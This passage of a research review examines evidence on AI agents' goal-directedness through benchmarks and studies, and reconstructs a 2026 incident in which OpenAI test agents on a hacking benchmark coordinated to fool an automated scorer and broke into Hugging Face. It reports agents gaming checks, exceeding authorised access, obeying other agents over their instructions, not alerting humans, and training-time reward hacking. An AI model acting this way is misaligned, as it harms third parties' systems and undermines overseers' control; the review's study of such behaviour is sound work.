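Some evidence from real work is less encouraging. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the work their own staff give it. Naam compares these results with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours projected from benchmark scores, and the ratios he reports imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His projection exaggerates the gap because it is much higher than the 80% figures in the table above, but even the table's 4.1 hours is about 20 times as long as 12 minutes. Critics have replied that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Real work also depends on background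 knowledge that METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks.

### The grant website

In The Transmitter, Zador expresses doubt about trusting an agent to submit a grant proposal through the US National Institutes of Health website. His doubt is about both whether an agent can use the website at all and whether anyone should rely on it to do so.

Agents have since become much better at using websites. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, such as those for a US tax return or an appointment at a motor vehicle office. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks done on a computer, the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

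A current agent could therefore probably find its way around the grant website. But a score of 72.6% on OSWorld means that it fails more than a quarter of the tasks. If an application had three stages, each as hard as a typical OSWorld task, and success at one didn't affect the others, an agent would complete all three only 38% of the time. Filling in a form may well be easier than the typical task, and a researcher could check everything before the agent submitted it, but leaving an agent to do it alone on the day of the deadline would still be risky.

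This kind of unreliability is poor evidence that agents lack goals. Many scientists have trouble with grant websites even though they want the money.

### Running a simulated business

METR's tasks end when the work is done, whereas an animal has to keep going from one day to the next. Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described in a paper in early 2025, comes closer to the animal's situation. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for months. It has to find suppliers by email, order stock, set prices and collect the takings, and it pays a fee of $2 a day. Each step is easy, but it is hard to keep doing them sensibly over thousands of actions.

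The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing. In one failure, the agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had, couldn't stock the machine, and decided that the business had closed, when it only needed to wait for the delivery. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

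The agent built one mistake on top of another, whereas a mouse that finds the pantry empty will usually come back another night. Backlund and Petersson found that such breakdowns did not seem to be caused by the agent's memory filling up, so a larger memory would probably not have helped.

Andon Labs later made a harder version that lasts a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with an average of about $8,000, again starting from $500. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Still, making a profit over a simulated year requires an agent to recover from at least some of its setbacks.

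The business gives the agent several things to balance, such as keeping cash in reserve and buying enough stock, but they all serve a single measure, which is money. A mouse has no comparable measure for weighing safety, food and sleep against each other, unless its brain evolved one.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether an agent can adapt to something unfamiliar. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe its games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. At each step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of the actions it can take. It gets no rules, no stated goal, and no reward for getting closer to success. It has to experiment, work out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning, and revise its guesses when they are wrong.

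According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve every game. The score compares how many actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline, set by people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. An agent that finds the answer only by trying everything gets little credit.

The best score was 0.51% at the launch and 7.78% in July. It then rose very quickly, according to ARC Prize's September results and the December results in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

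| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

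GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to keep track of the game and plan ahead.

The two columns differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning between actions and, like Codex, shortens the history when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's score. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

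Other harnesses prescribe more of how the model approaches a task. The one that Zeng and colleagues built requires the model to write a program that predicts how the game will behave, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the benchmark's public games. That score slightly overstates their performance, because Fable replayed any game on which Opus scored below 80, and the better score counted. NVIDIA (2026) also used an elaborate harness to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

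The objection that people supplied the missing agency in these cases by designing a clever harness is fair where the harness tells the model to behave like a scientist, but much less so where it only lets the model keep its own thoughts. Withholding those thoughts is like testing a mouse's ability to adapt while erasing most of its memory after every step. Scores also improved without any change to the models' weights, which suggests that the low scores in July reflected poor memory more than an inability to pursue a goal. For safety, the score with the better harness is usually more relevant, since companies will deploy whatever works best.

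ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence against the view that language models can follow only familiar patterns, but weaker evidence about the hardest problems animals face. The games are turn-based, so an agent can think for as long as it likes before acting, and it risks nothing worse than a low score. The agent also has to discover a goal the designers hid in the game, which is different from having a reason to care about one goal over another.

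### What these tests leave out

None of the four tests covers everything in Zador's account of agency, and they have some of the same gaps.

| Test | Where the goal comes from | How the tester judges success | Competing needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Written instructions | Usually an automatic check | None |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Written instructions | Whether the agent completed the task | None |
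| Vending-Bench | Instructions to run a business | Money at the end | Several, but all serve profit |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Hidden in the game | Levels completed and actions used | None |

These benchmarks keep the final goal the same from start to finish, so they don't test how an agent handles goals that change midway, as a mouse's do after a meal. A better test might have an agent manage a laboratory for a month, during which a grant falls through, a freezer fails and one experiment turns out to be pointless. The tester would check whether the agent dropped that experiment without being told to. Outcome devaluation, which psychologists use on rats, is a simple version of this test.

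Learning during deployment is another gap. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a game, and agents now do this faster than most people, but a game is far shorter than the months of experience that Sutton wants agents to learn from. To test learning over that span, researchers would have to leave an agent in one job for months and measure whether it made fewer mistakes at the end. Better records might be enough to make such learning possible. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for papers in the 2026 ARC Prize with a system that keeps all of a model's observations and actions and lets the model search them with code. It is unclear whether this would still work after a year, when the record would be enormous and much of it out of date.

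The tests also can't show whether an agent would act without a prompt, because a tester starts every run. A developer could easily build an agent that seemed to do so, by having a harness ask the model every hour whether anything needed doing. Whether this counts as acting unprompted depends on whether the timer is part of the agent. If so, the timer plays a role a little like hunger in a mouse, but it only makes the model consider acting, without giving it something to want as hunger does.

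## How coherent and stable their goals are

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks a necessary ability or because it has the ability but doesn't use it. Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 don't distinguish between these causes, so a higher score could mean that agents have become more skilled or that they use their skills more fully. These benchmarks also provide little evidence about whether an agent would keep the same goals on another day or when someone argued against those goals.

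### Effort compared with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has to achieve the goal it receives. Their measure is

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average score, *R*₀ is the score from random actions, and *R*\* is the score the model would get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose random actions score 10, the model could score 50, and it actually scores 40. Its goal-directedness is (40 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 0.75. A weaker model that could reach only 30, and did reach 30, would have a goal-directedness of 1 despite its lower score.

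Finding out what a model could have scored is difficult. Everitt and colleagues split toy-block tasks into parts, tested the model on each part separately, and used the results to simulate how well it would do on the full task if it performed every part as well as it had separately.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower it can from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
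| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and then build the towers, although one action in five may go wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes appears | The same three, plus carrying out a plan |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

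Measuring a block accurately takes some persistence because each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for a block 8 cm tall. The model can measure any number of times, and averaging 16 measurements would cut the error to 0.2 cm.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, on tasks with three to five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built poor towers without doing so. GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement.

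Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better on information gathering when instructed to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it still did much worse than its abilities allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a property of the model and not just the task. It is less clear what that property is. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block only once could be trying to do that instead of pursuing the goal in the prompt. Because the measure covers only the goal in the prompt, it can't show whether a model that scores 0.75 fell short of 1 because it was pursuing another goal.

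These models also predate most of the training on long tasks that produced today's agents. Willison's agent wrote its own web server to track down a scrollbar, which is the opposite of cutting corners. One session isn't a measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that current models still cut corners in the same way.

### Looking inside an agent that goes the wrong way

An agent may also miss its goal because it is mistaken about where the goal is. A mouse that runs to the wrong shelf is still looking for food. To tell whether an agent has made this kind of error or isn't pursuing the goal at all, researchers need evidence of what it believes about the world.

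In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers gave OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square. The model moved one square at a time, and about 97% of its moves were optimal on 7 by 7 grids, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This is consistent with the model responding to the goal's location and is evidence against a fixed habit, such as usually moving right.

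A useless key did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now did nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal, the model took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

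The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to decode the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified 70% to 75% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, so many of the errors may have come from the model representing the grid inaccurately. Some would match by chance, because there are only four possible moves.

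Other probes tested for plans in the model's internal activity. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time from activity before it reasoned in text, and 66.5% of the time from activity afterwards. From the activity before reasoning, a probe predicted the first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The layout of the grid became harder to decode after reasoning, perhaps because the activity then encoded more about the next step.

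A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, the researchers tried to change its behaviour by altering its internal activity as if the goal or the agent had moved. This worked only when they altered every layer at once. The study therefore gives good evidence that one small model acts on the goal's location in a simple puzzle, but weaker evidence about which internal states produce that behaviour.

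### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

If an agent is pursuing a wrong goal, we might expect it to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to test Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis that more intelligent systems behave less coherently. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

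Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Results over many runs | Always passes eight tests, and passes the ninth one time in ten | Passes each test nine times in ten |
| Share of tests failed | 10% | 10% |
| Bias² | 0.09 | 0.01 |
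| Variance | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Error incoherence | 10% | 90% |

If someone reruns the test, Agent A will probably fail it again, while Agent B will usually correct its mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. On all the tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

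Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more incoherent. A critic has suggested another explanation, that a long argument can make more of a question's possible answers look plausible. If so, some of the variation in the answers comes from the questions rather than the models.

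Model size had mixed effects. The larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In the larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

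Combining several answers to the same question makes errors more coherent. Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n* but doesn't change the bias. With a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, averaging nine answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 90% to 50%. This is less useful for an agent that takes actions, because an action such as deleting a file can't be averaged across runs.

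Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their summary gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry.

Critics objected that the measure, error incoherence, is of little use for answering that question. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't show how often a model fails or how coherently the model acts when it succeeds. A model that almost never failed could still have an error incoherence close to 100%. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that this would still be much better than consistent errors, because any goal the model wasn't trained to pursue would probably change from one run to the next. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to very capable systems.

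His reply is reasonable for harms that build up only over many runs. But the measure compares separate runs, not the steps within one. Suppose an agent steals money in one run and copies itself to another server in the next, pursuing each aim competently from start to finish. The measure would count these failures as incoherent, although either run could do serious damage.

High bias doesn't show that a model has a wrong goal either, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may be mistaken about the chemistry. The tests had clear right answers and gave models little reason to pursue other goals, and a model that was hiding its aims would presumably answer them well. Hägele and colleagues accept that hidden or open-ended goals are hard to study with their method, which needs a well-defined target. They also expect bias to dominate if developers reward the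 wrong thing, since a more capable model would then do the wrong thing more reliably, so they think their results make reward hacking relatively more important to study.

The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* for a 2026 conference called its measure "incoherence". The revised paper calls it "error-incoherence", and its summary describes the measure's relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". The link with longer reasoning is the most robust result. The experiments took place in summer 2025, when agents' time horizons (the length of tasks they can finish) were a small fraction of what they are now. Agents' total error on tasks of a given length has therefore fallen, but we can't infer from this how the remaining error divides between bias and variance.

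### Keeping a goal under pressure

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tried to talk an agent out of its goal. In a simulated investment firm, they told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and designed the available shares so that it couldn't do both. They then used emails and news stories to argue for the other goal, without ever ordering the agent to adopt it.

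The main measure of goal drift is how much the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal falls under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated a goal of maximising profits, the four models tested had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for a goal of minimising emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal". The messages most effective at causing drift appealed to helpfulness or avoiding harm, which developers train models to value.

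In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, notice when it had raised enough money, and return to its original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, which filled more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. The models were generally better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones they already owned.

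Arike and colleagues also tested whether agents drifted because the original instruction was so far back in the prompt. They replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most models drifted much less, so distance alone did not explain the drift. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own earlier outputs with random strings. Drift increased with the number of strings, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

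Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. Models that reasoned before acting usually recognised the right goal, though some still failed to pursue it effectively.

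In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the agent's instructions after 15 rounds to give it the opposite goal. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 kept pursuing the old one, as if the record of their own actions outweighed the new instruction. Claude usually switched when reasoning was turned on.

In Willison's session, a useful aim carried over from one model to the next through the transcript, but a mistaken aim can carry over the same way. Christiano argues that people can change an agent's goals by changing its prompt, but in a long session they may also have to remove part of the history, where such an aim could persist.

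A stable goal can still be a bad one. Menon and colleagues also had agents manage the queue in a simulated emergency department, with instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying in each round, and the agents received messages urging them to treat the sickest people first. Most of the newer models kept prioritising insured patients anyway. This counted as success in the study, though a hospital would have been better off with an agent that drifted from its instructions.

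### Preferences on paper

Agents in these experiments got their goals from a prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that models have without being given a goal. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

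P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time. When one set of numbers predicts most of a model's choices, its stated preferences are close to coherent.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes formed a cycle of the kind a money pump exploits, compared with the 25% expected if a model answered at random. Larger models were also more decisive, and the value they placed on a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked their highest-ranked option more than 60%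 of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed in future, but also more opposed to gaining power by force.

However, the method hides some inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent. Studies that varied the wording found less stability. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models' cultural preferences are erratic and depend heavily on context. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that using several phrasings reveals contradictions in models' moral preferences that a single phrasing misses.

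A badly worded prompt can also hide a stable preference. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) revisits an experiment on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The original prompt included the question "Should I pull the lever?", a request for advice that can trigger a refusal or an attempt to please the user. With the prompt reworded to avoid such problems, all four OpenAI models tested almost always chose to save more people.

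A model's values may be better described as a distribution than as one fixed set of answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which draws on about 150,000 model responses, takes this approach. It found a common core of values in advanced models, but also that their answers swing when someone repeats a question. Mazeika and colleagues' formula already allows for this through the spread σ, so a model can have a coherent average ranking and still give unpredictable answers when it ranks the options close together.

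### Whether stated preferences guide action

A coherent ranking is dangerous only if it affects what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether it does in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's preferences, such as which nationalities' lives to save and which policies to adopt. The rankings fitted to these preferences predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

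Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which version each entry came from.

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the entry written with it |
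|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, since they did so when asked to make an effort, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly did not reliably improve their writing.

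In the last row, however, models did worse work when winning would help a harmful cause, so a promised consequence can change their effort. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The models may therefore have been reacting to harmful requests as they were trained to, without weighing the outcome.

In Marks and colleagues' coin-flip test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the harmless task, which suggests that preferences sometimes influence outputs. But choosing the next word is a much smaller effect than working harder over a whole essay, and the tests used different models.

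These findings no longer seem to conflict once we distinguish three kinds of consistency. A model's stated preferences are consistent if its rankings of outcomes fit together when it is asked about them. Its behaviour is consistent within a task if it keeps to a goal and gets similar results when it repeats the work, and consistent across tasks if it favours the same outcomes when its instructions and circumstances change. A coding agent could rank 500 outcomes without any cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), but repair the same program differently in every run and drop the user's goal as soon as the session ended. Another could give contradictory answers about trolley problems but reliably protect its access to a server whenever it had a job to do.

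The argument that an AI might behave well under supervision so that it can pursue other aims later depends on its goals being consistent across tasks, which is the hardest kind of consistency to measure. Zhou and Ackerman come closest to measuring it, but they tested only whether preferences affect the quality of writing. A more direct experiment would give an agent unrelated jobs, such as booking travel, editing code and dividing a budget, each with a chance to favour the same outcome by doing the job slightly worse. If the agent kept taking those chances without being told to, that would show an aim that came from its training rather than its prompt. None of these studies included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which have had far more training on long tasks and are the models for which the answer matters most.

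## Whether their goals depart from what they were asked to do

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is an unusually well-documented case of agents pursuing something other than the task in their instructions, though it was not designed as an experiment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

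### What the agents were trying to achieve

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

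Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness gave them no way to reach the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

Within hours, the agents found a general way to work out the flag for any task without using the weakness. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They then spent most of their joint effort trying to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include this check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

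Their mistake is evidence about agency. In a hacking test, submitting the right flag normally earns the reward, so an agent acting purely from habit would probably have submitted it and stopped. Many of these agents instead read that a flag alone would not count, and went on working for days to make it count. Like the rats that pressed a lever less once its food made them ill, they changed what they did because of new information about an outcome. The comparison is imperfect because some agents did submit. Many other runs ended abruptly on 12 July, probably because something outside the agents stopped them, so nobody knows what those agents would have done.

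To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or other shared resources | 66 |
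| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The disagreement matters little here, because most agents had both aims, and both were ways to pass without doing the task as instructed.

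These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, produced the classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it may have made the agents' motives look better, or their teamwork more impressive, than they were. Even an accurate summary of an agent's written reasoning might not give the real cause of its behaviour, as Turpin and colleagues showed with biased prompts in 2023.

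### Agents that risked their own score

Some agents put their own task at risk to help others. An agent normally can't learn how the scorer works, because its run ends when it submits an answer. Several agents therefore arranged for information about the scorer to reach the message board after they had finished, even though a malfunction could have made them fail. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their run or make their task impossible to complete. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them to keep their word.

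One agent called off its experiment after estimating that it had more than a 10% chance, and perhaps more than 20%, of spoiling the agent's own task, but less than a 5% chance of making a useful difference. Another agent agreed to end its run early with a very large budget left, reasoning that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". Both agents compared the expected effects of their options, as goal-directed agency requires, though they reached opposite decisions.

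The volunteers may have given up less than it seems. Many had already seen the flag by an illegitimate route and believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. But they still had nothing to gain by helping. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams when they have a tool for it, and it thinks this training generalised to agents that were supposed to work alone. If so, the agents may have helped out of a habit of cooperation rather than concern for the group's success.

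The shared work also lasted longer than some of the agents that started it. The agent that set up the message board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent coordinated hundreds of others, many with different tasks. This goes beyond pursuing one task in one session, but it isn't clear evidence that each agent had lasting aims of its own. The aim was written on the message board, where every new agent could read it, much as a second model kept working on Willison's scrollbar because of the transcript in his session.

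The group was also far from perfectly coordinated. Agents overloaded systems that others were using and ignored requests to pause. One proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

### Obedience or instrumental behaviour

Some experts think the agents did as they were told. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denies that the AI ran amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). On this view, OpenAI set a task without proper boundaries, and cheating was the way to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagrees in the same article. He calls the model's behaviour rogue because it went so far beyond what OpenAI intended, though he doesn't think the model had developed malicious goals of its own. Both spoke in July,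 when most people assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

Others see the attack as the kind of instrumental behaviour that AI safety researchers have long predicted. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that the AI was in some sense doing what it was told, but says "that's how misalignment was always going to work". The AI in the famous paperclip story is also following an order. Alexander argues that text prediction alone gave models little reason to behave like this, but that training on tasks makes an agent want to succeed at the task in front of it, to repeat the kinds of action that brought success before, and to gain abilities that would make it more successful in general.

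The agents' comments suggest that they were not simply following instructions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this restriction at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. One wrote that the user had authorised it to attack only the target program's server. Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt, so outsiders can't check its wording.

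Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, told Scientific American that the model was "just doing what it was optimized to do". An agent that disobeys its instructions can still be acting as it was trained to, if the training rewarded passing tests by any route. In Shea's terms, its purpose would still be imposed, even though nobody wanted it.

The agents also obeyed one another. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because its instructions did not permit harm to real systems outside the test. Another agent, which had no authority, then posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The first agent knew about the limit but took the message as authorisation and carried on. This also fits Yudkowsky's view that what an AI says may not control what it does.

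An agent that knowingly breaks a rule to reach a goal is behaving as the instrumental reading predicts. Other details support that reading. Agents collected credentials and access that had no immediate use for their own tasks. The main coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the program it had to break into, and it appears to have lost interest in the attack once others found no connection, which it would have had no reason to do if it valued access for its own sake.

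But many agents joined without working out how the attack would help them. They often had only a vague hope of finding something and took whatever role was open. Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, more than 90% took part. Some of this looks more like following a crowd than planning. In the experiments on goal drift, agents that took over from a model that had drifted from its goal often continued to drift, and the many messages about the attack may have had a similar effect.

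Some ethical limits held as well. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. The objection was inconsistent, since both agents were taking part in a break-in, but agents that cared only about the score would have judged the email by whether it would work. A few agents refused to join the attack. None of those in the transcripts alerted a human, though, and a search found only three to six that had considered it.

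The incident therefore supports a modest version of the long-standing prediction. Thorstad had argued a month earlier that the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to show that AI would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. These agents sought access to other organisations' computers to get a test result. They tried hard to deceive an automated scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to avoid detection by people. Astral Codex Ten cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. It classifies this incident as misbehaviour.

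### How training may have contributed

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, a question outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. They also couldn't test the unreleased model, so they couldn't find out what it would have done with different instructions or a solvable task.

OpenAI's own reports describe agents that went outside the limits of their tasks during training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received the reward. In another task, described in OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent succeeded by taking control of the computer it was working on and changing the time there. OpenAI found that such probing increased during a training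 run that contributed to the unreleased model. Rewarding finished tasks had strengthened not just persistence but also a tendency to break out of the limits of the task.

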